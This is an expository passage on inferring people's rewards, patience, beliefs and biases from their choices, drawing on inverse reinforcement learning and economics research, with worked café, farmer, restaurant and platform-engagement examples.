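Another example comes from the American drug insurance plans that Finkelstein and colleagues studied in 2015. Patients paid 25% of the cost of further drugs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then 100% until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looks ahead and is close to that limit late in the year starts cutting back before the price goes up.

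Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, discuss an application to margarine. Households tend to stick with the brand they bought last, so a shopper who looks ahead should consider that brand's future price. The price of a rival brand doesn't change how much she gets out of buying this one today, but it affects what she can expect from later purchases. An earlier study of these households used this restriction to estimate a γ of 0.41 per week. At that rate, a benefit four weeks away counts for only 3% of its value. The estimate may reflect how far ahead people think when buying margarine more than how patient they are in general.

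Even a valid exclusion restriction can leave more than one possible discount factor. In the stamp example everything ends tomorrow, so the value of tomorrow doesn't depend on γ. In a longer problem, tomorrow's value includes everything that follows, discounted by the same γ that the observer is trying to find. Since γ affects both how large a difference in future value is and how much the person cares about it, the same response could come from an impatient person facing a large difference or a patient person facing a small one. Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three states and two actions in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the data exactly.

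Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, the number of candidate discount factors is finite if we leave out values very close to 1. With a deadline, there are at most as many candidates as periods remaining. The answer is unique when the effects of today's decision disappear after one period. This happens in Rust's bus problem, because installing a new engine always resets the mileage to zero. But the method also needs two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run, which they consider questionable in this case.

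The observer can narrow the candidates further with a second exclusion restriction, since the true γ has to satisfy both equations. She could instead assume a formula for the reward with a few unknown numbers. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a 2018 study showed that γ is then generically unique, meaning unique except in exceptional cases.

Another advantage of exclusion restrictions is that data can contradict them. If the woman with one stamp bought coffee less often than the woman with none, no γ between 0 and 1 would fit, so the observer would know that one of her assumptions was wrong.

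One of those assumptions is the softmax formula, which she used to turn a 20% chance of staying at home into a value of 1.61. Abbring and Daljord report a result by Norets and Tang that an observer who doesn't know the shape of the noise can narrow γ only to a set of possible values, even with a formula for the reward. If the observer assumes almost nothing about the noise, every γ from 0 to 1 fits.

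### People who look different distances ahead

People who want the same thing can differ in patience. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of doctors who take patients off ventilators. All of them want the patient to recover, but some are more aggressive because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. Cao and colleagues had shown that observing two people with different, known discount factors can be enough to determine their shared reward up to a constant. Yao and colleagues studied the case where the discount factors are unknown.

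They assume softmax choice and a reward that depends only on the state. Each additional person supplies one equation for every combination of state and action, but adds only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor. With enough people, no reward should therefore satisfy all the equations if the discount factors are wrong.

Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated problems. In one, the agent chooses between a small reward nearby and a large one far away, and in another it can earn a large reward by risking a fall from a cliff. They gave the observer the exact policies of three agents and tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In all three problems, only the true combination was consistent with any reward function.

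Two agents were not enough to identify the discount factors. In the simplest of the three problems, every pair tested was consistent with some reward function, and about 40% of these reward functions transferred badly to new tasks.

Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that observing people with different planning horizons identifies both rewards and discount factors. The evidence is narrower, because it comes from a search over three simulated problems, not a general theorem. Observing more people doesn't always help, as the café example shows. If several men share the same rewards, β and belief about seats, each man's log-odds equal his own γ times the same number, so each new man adds one observation and one unknown. The observer can learn that one man is 1.6 times as patient as another, but not how patient either of them is.

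Estimation is also harder than identification. One of the two algorithms that Yao and colleagues propose ranked the three agents correctly by patience in every problem, but did not recover their exact discount factors.

### Detecting present bias

A single discount factor may not correctly describe a person's patience. In an example from Richard Thaler, many people prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. If eating an apple is equally rewarding on any day, no single γ can produce both choices.

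Economists often describe such people as present-biased. A present-biased person multiplies everything in the future by an extra factor b between 0 and 1, so she tries to maximise

r₀ + b·(γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …).

With b = 0.4 and γ close to 1, two apples tomorrow are worth about 0.8, which is less than one apple now. When both options are a year away, b shrinks their values equally, so two apples are worth more than one.

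Abbring and colleagues show that an observer needs at least three periods and two exclusion restrictions to recover b and γ separately when the person correctly foresees her own future bias. In the second-to-last period, the only future is the final period, which has a weight of b·γ, so any number of restrictions there will reveal only this product. A choice made one period earlier also depends on the final period, but with a weight of b·γ². An observer who knows both weights can divide the second by the first to get γ.

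This works in theory but needs a lot of data. Abbring and colleagues simulated three-period choices with b = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. The method recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. They then drew 100 data sets of a million people each. The estimates of b and γ were imprecise and spread along the curve b·γ = 0.4, so the data determined the product fairly well but not b and γ separately. When they fitted a model without present bias to such data, it gave a discount factor of 0.40. An analyst using that model would have had a precise estimate and no warning that it combined present bias with the discount factor.

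They recommend looking for evidence closer to what present bias means. One kind is a reversal of preference like the one with the apples, although even this could arise if the person was hungrier today. Another is a willingness to pay for commitment. Someone who locks up her savings so that she can't spend them next month gives up options and gets no immediate reward, which makes sense if she expects to be tempted. This second test would miss a person who is present-biased but doesn't realise it, because she would see no reason to commit herself.

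### What people believe about the consequences

The pessimistic man in the café example thinks B is full half the time. If B always has room, an observer who assumes the man knows this will conclude that a day in B is worth 1 more to him than a day in A, when the true difference is 2. The mistake matters once somebody tells him the truth, because his probability of choosing B then rises from 62% to 73%, while the original man's does not change.

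Most applied work rules out this possibility by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about the dynamics match the real dynamics. The observer can then count how often each action leads to each state and use those frequencies as the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It is fairly plausible for a man who has gone to the same café hundreds of times, since he would have noticed the empty seats, but much less so for decisions people make once or twice in their lives and for options they have never tried.

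In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued that economists should measure expectations instead of assuming them, because observed choices are often consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. A teenager who decides against university may not care much about money, or she may think that a degree would hardly raise her earnings. Researchers can survey her about what she expects to earn with and without a degree, and how sure she is. They can then replace the assumption of rational expectations with her answers, or use her answers to check whether that assumption was reasonable.

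Economists have traditionally been wary of relying on what people say. Survey respondents tend to round their probabilities to the nearest 5%, and some seem to say 50% when they mean they have no idea. People may also act on beliefs that differ from the ones they state. But researchers who assume what people believe instead of asking can also be wrong, and choices alone may never reveal the error.

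Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs from choices when they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of where professional tennis players aim their serves. The server's reward is plausibly 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the choice of serve then shows how the player thinks each direction affects his chances.

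In a simplified version, suppose a player believes his chance of winning the point is higher by d if he serves wide than if he serves down the middle. Let D be the chance he thinks he has of winning the game from deuce, when the score is level.

- At 40–30 he is one point from winning. If he wins the point he wins the game, and if he loses it the score goes to deuce, so the wide serve raises his chance of winning the game by d·(1 − D).
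- At 30–40 he is one point from losing. If he wins the point the score goes to deuce, and if he loses it he loses the game, so the wide serve raises his chance by d·D.

If his log-odds of serving wide are 0.2 at 40–30 and 0.6 at 30–40, then D is three times 1 − D, so he believes he wins 75% of games from deuce. β and d cancel out if they are the same at both scores. We could then compare the 75% with his actual record, which would test rational expectations instead of assuming them. However, few activities have a reward this clear.

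### When the worth of money depends on what happens

Decision theorists came across a similar problem when they tried to infer beliefs from bets. Suppose a rice farmer can bet on whether her field will flood this spring. If she is equally happy with a bet that pays £10 if it floods and one that pays £10 if it doesn't, it seems natural to conclude that she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

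This conclusion assumes that a pound is worth the same to her either way. But without a flood her harvest will be poor, and she may then need the money more. Compare two farmers:

| | Probability of a flood | Probability of no flood | Worth of £1 after a flood | Worth of £1 without a flood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First farmer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second farmer | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 3/2 |

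A bet pays £x after a flood and £y otherwise. To the first farmer it is worth ½·1·x + ½·1·y. To the second it is worth ⅔·¾·x + ⅓·(3/2)·y. Both equal ½x + ½y, so the two farmers agree about every bet, although the second thinks a flood is twice as likely as no flood. When utility depends on the state, bets reveal only the product of probability and utility. The standard theory of subjective probability, due to Leonard Savage, gets a unique probability by treating utility as the same in every state.

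The economist Jacques Drèze, in work he began in 1961 and extended in 1987, found a way to separate the two by using actions that change the odds. Suppose the farmer can open a sluice gate that makes a flood more likely. Whether she wants to open it depends on how well off she would be in each state, not on how likely the states were to begin with.

Suppose the observer finds a pair of payments, one for a flood and one for no flood, at which a farmer doesn't mind whether the gate is open or closed. He then raises the payment for no flood by £1. To make the first farmer indifferent again, he has to raise the payment for a flood by £1 too. For the second farmer he has to raise it by £2, because a pound is worth twice as much to her without a flood. She still values bets on the two outcomes equally, so she must think a flood is twice as likely as no flood, which gives probabilities of 2/3 and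 1/3. The observer doesn't need to know how much the gate changes the odds. The harvest doesn't affect the result either, because its value is the same before and after he changes the payments.

In Drèze's own theory, the observer doesn't need to see the action. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the farmer will hold a bet on a flood or a bet on no flood. If she can influence the flood, she will want to know the result before she decides what to do about the gate. Otherwise, early news is no use to her. A preference for hearing early is therefore a sign that she thinks she can change the odds. The method only works for events that people can influence to a large enough extent, so it would not work for bets on the weather.

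Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a different solution in 1983, which also covers events beyond anyone's control. They add hypothetical choices in which the probabilities are given. If we ask the second farmer to imagine that the chance of a flood is exactly 1/2, she will say she would rather win £10 if there is no flood than £10 if there is one, and further questions of this kind reveal that a pound is worth twice as much to her without a flood. If her utilities are the same when she makes real bets, the observer can then work out her beliefs from those bets. But the observer has to trust her answers about imaginary situations, much as Manski has to trust what people say about their expectations. In later work, Karni returned to actions that change the odds, but had people choose an action and a bet together, so that the observer sees both.

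## Telling a preference from a systematic error

Softmax choice treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes go in the same direction every time. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She probably wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, but she might also have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who knows that people tend to underestimate such tasks can correct for this bias, while one who doesn't has to infer both her errors and her goals from the same behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, argue that a known bias can even make rewards easier to infer.

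### Several readings of one policy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The planner is everything that turns the reward function into a policy, including the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. Any combination of planner and reward that produces the observed policy fits the data perfectly.

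For example, a man goes to café B every day, although café A is also open. Here are four readings of his policy:

| Reading | Reward for choosing A | Reward for choosing B | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes to B whatever the rewards are |
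| Habitual | 1 | 0 | Goes to the café he has always gone to |

A friend of his might tell us that the last explanation is correct, but we can't learn this from his visits, because all four explanations predict the same ones. Any reward function fits the visits if we combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and goes to B.

Changing the environment removes the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied, but not this one. If the observer moves café A next door to the man's house, she can add his response to her description of his policy and construct new readings of the longer policy. A man who maximises a reward behaves the same in every environment as a man who minimises its negative, so no experiment on their behaviour can tell them apart.

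### Why simplicity doesn't select the right reading

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the anti-rational reading by preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists often deal with explanations that seem absurd, as this one does. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates both.

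We can turn a program for the planner and the reward into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No compatible planner-reward pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. We can also turn a program for the policy into a program for the rational, anti-rational or indifferent reading by adding a short instruction. For instance, the rational reading gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. These three readings are therefore close to the minimum possible complexity.

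A realistic account of a person is probably further from the minimum, because it has to specify the strength of each bias in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A realistic planner would have to reproduce the size of this effect and account for why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

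This last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true planner and reward have the shortest program. The problem of opposite rewards is harder to avoid, because we can reverse both the true planner and the true reward by adding two minus signs, which hardly changes the length of the program in any reasonable language.

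The consequences could be serious for anyone acting on the inferred reward. Suppose an assistant books one of two cafés for the man every day, and each café is worth between −1 and 1 to him. He loses at most 2 a day, which happens when the assistant books a café worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the assistant tosses a coin, his average loss is at most 1 a day. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that no policy can guarantee a regret (the value lost compared with the best policy) below half the maximum. The proof relies on a reward and its negative both still being possible, since a policy that does well under one does badly under the other. If the assistant assumes nothing about the man's planner, even watching him for years can't guarantee a lower average loss than tossing a coin.

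Yet people judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope a few would be enough to infer the rest from data.

A poker example illustrates the difficulty. Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that his cards are probably worse. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Her reward in one case is the exact negative of her reward in the other. To tell which is true in practice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But this assumes that she then plays sensibly, which is itself a normative assumption.

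### Assuming that people sometimes choose well

Economists have proposed similar methods, which use choices that are easy to interpret to help explain those that aren't. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, begin with bets, since it is usually safe to assume that people prefer more money. The bets reveal a person's beliefs, which the researcher compares with the true probabilities. If the two differ, the researcher looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret other choices.

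Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row. We offer her a choice between winning $1 with probability 1 − r if the next flip is tails, and winning $1 with probability r if it is heads. If she switches from the first bet to the second at r = 0.55, she believes that the probability of tails is 0.55. She switches at 0.45 after seeing six tails, and at 0.5 after seeing no flips. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is "due".

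Now she chooses between two more gambles after six heads. One gives her blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and the other gives the reverse. If she chooses the first, we can infer that she likes blueberries more, because she thinks tails is more likely. An observer who assumed she knew the true probabilities could not have learned this, since both gambles give her each fruit half the time.

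She may still have no false beliefs and just enjoy betting on a change. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because it is odd and we learn nothing from it about her taste in fruit. Rejecting it seems reasonable, but her bets alone don't rule it out.

People can also mispredict their own tastes. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest asking someone to bet on whether she will order a starter or a main course at a later meal. If she bets on the main course whenever she is hungry now, but later orders according to how hungry she is then, she has underestimated how much her tastes will change. Their paper *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) describes an experiment by Giordano and colleagues (2002) that found a similar pattern. Long-term heroin addicts chose how much to pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose paid significantly less than those going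 without, although the future situation was the same for both.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This is more cautious than trying to recover a true reward function. Suppose a woman picks fruit over cake when she orders lunch a day ahead, but picks cake over fruit at the table. Under this rule, we can't rank fruit and cake from her choices. If she never picks liver when fruit is available, we can still conclude that fruit is better for her than liver.

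A researcher who thinks one of these settings leads to mistakes can leave out the choices made in it. Fruit counts as better than cake if the researcher leaves out the choices made at the table, and cake counts as better if the researcher leaves out those made a day ahead. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the pattern of choices can't show which to leave out. Some people would say the woman lacks self-control at the table, while others would say she can only appreciate cake properly when it is in front of her.

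Another option is to let people identify their own mistakes. Nielsen's *When Choices Are Mistakes* describes a laboratory experiment that gave people an incentive to report which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke one of their rules. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised choices that broke them.

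This gives researchers a way to identify mistakes that doesn't depend on their own views. But people's judgements about rationality can change too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky (1974), in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

A person's choices may not reveal how well off she is, even if she makes no mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) consider someone who always shares when she has the chance. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid feeling guilty and would be happier if nobody asked her to. Her choices are the same in both cases, because she never gets to choose whether to have the option.

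### Learning the bias from tasks with known rewards

An observer who already knows what a person wants in some tasks can learn how the person plans, and then use that knowledge to infer rewards in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this idea in simulations, using a neural network as the planner. The network takes an environment and a reward function as input and outputs a policy.

They simulated twelve kinds of people finding their way around grids of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. Six of these people chose without random noise:

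- one was a perfect optimiser;
- two discounted the future inconsistently, and only one of these two foresaw their own temptations;
- one looked only a few steps ahead;
- one was overconfident about where each move would lead, and one was underconfident.

The other six were the same people with softmax noise added.

For each kind of person, Shah and colleagues first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. They then fixed the network and searched for the rewards that best explained the person's policy in 1,000 new tasks. A second method, which used no known rewards, started with a network that imitated a perfect optimiser and then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 tasks. Other versions assumed the person was optimal or a softmax chooser. To score each method, they planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward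 the plan earned. The table gives averages over their results.

| Method | People without noise | People with softmax noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network that assumes a perfect optimiser | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network adjusted without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning that assumes a near-perfect optimiser | 96% | 48% |

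Both learning methods did better overall than the networks with a fixed assumption, mostly because they adapted to whether the person was noisy. Learning did no better than assuming a perfect optimiser for people without noise, four of whom planned with a bias and one of whom foresaw that bias and planned around it. Learning helped most clearly for people who were both noisy and inconsistent about the future. For them, training on known rewards earned about 99% of the maximum, compared with about 76% when assuming softmax choice.

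Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a bias helps much less than using a neural network as the planner hurts. Their results support this when people's choices contain no noise, where exact planning with a slightly wrong assumption earned 96%. But when the choices were noisy, the same method did far worse than the learned planners. Better networks could also reduce the loss.

The second method worked only because it started from a perfect optimiser. Without this starting point, its score fell from 86% to 3%, as we would expect if nothing in the data distinguishes maximising a reward from minimising its negative. Both methods also assume that people have the same biases in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

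### Distorted feedback that choices don't reveal

A person may reason well and still choose badly because she misperceives the results of her choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when an observer can detect such misperception. It uses a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly picks one of several options, and each option succeeds with a fixed probability that she doesn't know.

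Suppose a woman has lunch at one of four restaurants every day, and each meal is either good or bad. For each restaurant, she has a probability distribution over how often its meals are good. Every day she draws a random number from each distribution and goes to the restaurant with the highest number. This rule, called Thompson sampling, leads her to try restaurants she is unsure about as well as those she likes. The observer sees where she goes but not whether the meals are good.

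Biechy and colleagues call a distortion in what a person registers static if it doesn't depend on what she expects. Suppose she registers 75% of good meals and 15% of bad meals as good.

| | Restaurant 1 | Restaurant 2 | Restaurant 3 | Restaurant 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meals that are good | 20% | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| Meals she registers as good | 27% | 45% | 51% | 36% |

An unbiased woman lives in another town, where the true percentages are those in the second row. If the two women start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to register a good meal on the first day, wherever they go. They therefore have the same chances of holding any particular beliefs on the second day, and of making any particular choice. The same argument applies to every later day. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two women's choices have the same distribution however long the observer watches.

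In simulations, three statistical methods were used to tell such users apart, using up to 800 choices from each user. All three were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. An observer who could see the actual results could separate the users, because she would know which town each woman lived in.

The distortion can even reverse her ranking of the options. If the woman registers 30% of good meals and 80% of bad meals as good, she will come to favour the worst restaurant. An observer who assumes her choices reflect her preferences will recommend that restaurant to her.

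### Exposing confirmation bias with forced failures

Confirmation bias is different because the distortion depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the woman registers every good meal correctly, but the more she expects a good meal, the more likely she is to register a bad one as good. Each bad meal can then make her more confident in the restaurant.

Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on her initial beliefs, this gives her a positive probability of going to an inferior restaurant forever. They simulated 4,000 biased users who started with a favourable belief about an option that succeeded 50% of the time, while the best option succeeded 80% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, 46% were stuck on the inferior option. Compared with always choosing the best option, biased users lost on average 17 times as much as unbiased users did.

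The observer can use the same tendency to detect the bias. She makes the user pick one option several times in a row, makes it fail every time, and then lets the user choose freely. If the user stays with that option, the observer concludes that the user is biased.

In the main simulation of this test, users start as if they had already seen the option succeed five times and fail once, so they expect it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user counts 5 successes in 22 attempts and expects 23%. A biased user who registers every failure as a success counts 21 and expects 95%. Users expect the other options to succeed 33% and 38% of the time, so the unbiased user will usually switch to one of them and the biased user will almost always stay.

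Biechy and colleagues derived a formula for a block length guaranteed to be long enough. They also tested a version in which the observer doesn't force any choices but makes the option fail whenever the user picks it. An unbiased user soon stops picking the option, while a biased user continues.

| Accuracy of the test | Guaranteed block length | Forced choices needed in simulation | Rounds needed without forced choices | Failures for an unbiased user, with and without forced choices |
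| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 105 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 and 4.8 |
| 90% | 180 | 11.2 | 16.6 | 11.2 and 8.1 |
| 95% | 260 | 16.1 | 27.0 | 16.1 and 9.6 |

The biased users in these simulations were extremely biased. With Biechy and colleagues' settings, they initially recognised only about 1 failure in 3,600. The formal guarantee of 95% accuracy applies only if a user with the same starting beliefs recognises no more than about 1 in 400. The test still worked in simulations with weaker biases. It needed 18 forced choices when users initially recognised about 1 failure in 12, and 24 when they recognised 1 in 9. In the 1 in 9 case, the non-coercive version did not reach the target within 600 rounds.

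Forced failures don't expose every static distortion. Suppose the biased woman misses a quarter of her good meals but never registers a bad meal as good. When the observer makes a meal bad, she and the unbiased woman in the other town both register it as bad, so their choices remain identical however many failures the observer forces. A forced success would affect them differently, because only the biased woman could miss it, but Biechy and colleagues study only forced failures. If the biased woman sometimes registers bad meals as good, forced failures do affect the two women differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't establish how many the observer would need to tell them apart.

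They also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching the user. Their impossibility proof covers only static distortions. Since confirmation bias changes with the user's beliefs, it may leave some trace in ordinary choices.

### Tests with a language model

Biechy and colleagues also gave the records of simulated users to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and asked it to identify the biased ones. When the users had a static distortion and the records contained only their choices, the model was right 49–51% of the time. When the users had confirmation bias and the records included the forced failures, it was right 68% of the time with forced choices and 55% without them.

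The model's confidence scores were more informative than its yes-or-no answers. With forced choices, a randomly chosen biased user got a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased user up to 92% of the time. The records therefore gave the model useful information, but its cutoff for classifying a user as biased was in the wrong place.

In another test, the model played the user. Biechy and colleagues gave it a description of an option's past record, followed by a new result, and asked whether the option had succeeded. It reported every success correctly but misreported up to 35% of failures as successes, more often when the past record was better. This resembles confirmation bias, but the model still reported most failures correctly, whereas the theorem concerns users who miss almost all of them. The test is also weak evidence about people, and Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that they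 haven't tested their model of bias on human users.

### The cost of withholding rewards

Biechy and colleagues say that sixteen failures in a row would severely frustrate real users and could make them lose trust or leave. The non-coercive version reduces the number of failures by 40% for an unbiased user, but not for a biased user, who keeps choosing the option that the observer has made fail. This version also still interferes with the results without the user's knowledge.

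The test can also give the wrong answer about real people. Someone may keep going to a restaurant after several bad meals because she has good reason to think it is having a bad week. Another person, who does have a confirmation bias, may stop going because she is annoyed. Even when the diagnosis is correct, the observer can't tell from it how to help.

Biechy and colleagues conclude that fabricating results should be strictly prohibited, which would rule out using their own procedure on unsuspecting users. They recommend low-stakes experiments in which participants have consented and can check the evidence against their beliefs for themselves. An observer should also stop once further information isn't worth the burden on the user.

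They suggest that data from many users in the same environment could reduce this burden further. If the observer can work out from the whole group how good each option really is, she may be able to classify most users by watching them, and intervene only with the few who remain unclear. But this requires knowing something about which environments are likely. Otherwise, a population of biased users could look like an unbiased population in a different environment.

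### Impulses and considered wishes

Online platforms face a similar problem, since they can measure how long people stay but not whether they are glad they did. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep emptying it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guests love crisps or wish the host would take the bowl away.

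In their model, a user looks at one post after another. Her considered side gets a value v from each post while she is still interested, and after each post she remains interested with probability q. Each post also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. With probability p, a post triggers an impulse to see the next one, whether or not she is still interested. If she visits the platform, the expected number of posts she sees is

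1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net value of her visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the posts she wants to see, and the second covers those she sees on impulse after losing interest. She visits only if the net value is positive.

Suppose two users both have v = 6 and W = 1. Anna has q = 0.8 and p = 0, so she wants to see five posts on average and then leaves. Beth has q = 0 and p = 0.8, so she wants to see one post but stays for four more on average. Anna's visits are worth 25 to her on average, and Beth's are worth only 1 to her. Their session lengths have the same distribution, because swapping p and q doesn't change it, so the platform can't tell the two users apart from session lengths alone, however much data it collects.

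Experiments don't help if the platform measures only engagement. Suppose it tries out new posts on Anna and her average session grows from five posts to nine. The value of her visit rises from 25 to 45 if the posts hold her interest for longer, but falls to 21 if they trigger impulses. With even stronger impulses, her sessions could grow to almost 30 posts on average, and her visits would be worth almost nothing to her. If the impulses were any stronger than that, she would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some heavy users suddenly quit.

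Engagement is a good guide to value when impulses are weak and all posts are about equally valuable. To find out whether these conditions hold, the platform needs evidence other than engagement. It could ask users how many posts they wanted to see. Beth would say one, and since she sees five, the platform could work out that p/(1 − p) = 4, and so p = 0.8. It could also ask users how satisfied they were after each session. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the posts are probably valuable but also hard to stop looking at. Surveys produce much less data than ordinary use, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check when engagement is a reliable guide.

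The platform could also change the environment by adding reminders to take a break. In the model, a reminder works like a post that has no value, triggers no impulse and doesn't use up the user's interest. If the platform replaces a fifth of posts with reminders, Anna still sees five real posts on average, while Beth sees only 2.4. The platform can therefore tell apart two users it couldn't distinguish from the original data, and the reminders also raise the value of Beth's visits from 1 to about 3.

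These conclusions assume that a user's considered wishes are her real preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this view openly, but it is another normative assumption. We would make the same kind of assumption if we counted only the lunch orders the woman made a day ahead and ignored her choice of cake at the table. Someone else might think that Beth, on reflection, underrates the pleasure of looking at posts.

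Users can also try to correct the platform's mistake themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to open something, but impulsively how long to stay. Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works, but listens to her favourite singer for 10 minutes and to calm music for only 5. If she always accepts calm music, a service that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless she turns the singer down more than half the time.

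This means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to reject something, can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to look. The signal lets her say what she wants on reflection without having to stop listening.

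## How changing the environment pins down the reward

When only the reward is hidden, an observer can often remove the ambiguity left by potential shaping by changing the environment. In the example of the man with the two cafés, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the true reward gives him 1 for each day in B. The rival reward gives him 1 for deciding to move to B and −1 for deciding to leave it. Under either reward, he would choose B 62.2% of the time.

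Now suppose the cafés get busier, and his attempts to switch succeed only half the time. When an attempt fails, he spends another day where he was.

With the true reward, the advantage of being in B over being in A rises from 1 to 4/3, because B is harder to reach. Trying to switch from A raises his chance of being in B tomorrow by a half, so it is worth ½ × 0.5 × 4/3 = 1/3 to him after discounting. He therefore tries with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/3)) = 0.583.

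With the rival reward, he enjoys deciding to move to B even when the move fails, and after a failure he can enjoy deciding again the next evening. Being in A is now better than being in B by 4/3. Trying to switch gives him 1 at once and lowers his discounted future value by 1/3. The net gain is 2/3, so he tries with probability 0.661.

The observer can now tell the true reward from its rival just by counting choices. After about 230 evenings, the evidence will on average favour the true reward by 20 to 1. Under the old arrangement, the odds would not have changed however many evenings the observer watched.

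### What stays hidden in both environments

She has ruled out one rival, but infinitely many other rewards also fitted the original choices. To see whether they can be ruled out too, we can list every change to the reward that would leave behaviour the same in each environment. These changes are potential shaping, which depends on the dynamics, so the two environments have different lists. We write φ for the shaping function in the original environment and ψ for the one in the new environment.

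| Decision | Unnoticed change when switching always works | Unnoticed change when switching works half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | −0.5φ(A) | −0.5ψ(A) |
| Stay in B | −0.5φ(B) | −0.5ψ(B) |
| Switch from A | 0.5φ(B) − φ(A) | 0.25ψ(B) − 0.75ψ(A) |
| Switch from B | 0.5φ(A) − φ(B) | 0.25ψ(A) − 0.75ψ(B) |

A change that goes unnoticed in both environments must appear in both columns, so the two entries in each row must be equal. The first two rows give ψ(A) = φ(A) and ψ(B) = φ(B). The third row then becomes

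0.5φ(B) − φ(A) = 0.25φ(B) − 0.75φ(A),

which simplifies to φ(B) = φ(A). Every entry in the table is now −0.5φ(A), so the change adds the same number to every reward. Only a constant can go unnoticed in both environments.

The observer can also solve for the reward directly. For each decision, the formula that recovers a reward from a policy and a value function must give the same reward in both environments. With 62.2% in the old environment and 58.3% in the new one, the equations have one solution up to a constant, in which both decisions are worth 0 in A and 1 in B. She no longer needs to assume an anchor action or that his reward depends only on where he is.

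Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same mechanism in terms of information. They measure how sensitive the person's policy is, under given dynamics, to each possible change in the reward. If the policy is not sensitive to a change, no number of demonstrations under those dynamics will reveal it. Information from different dynamics adds up, so demonstrations in a second environment can reveal changes that those in the first could not.

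### The theorem for two environments

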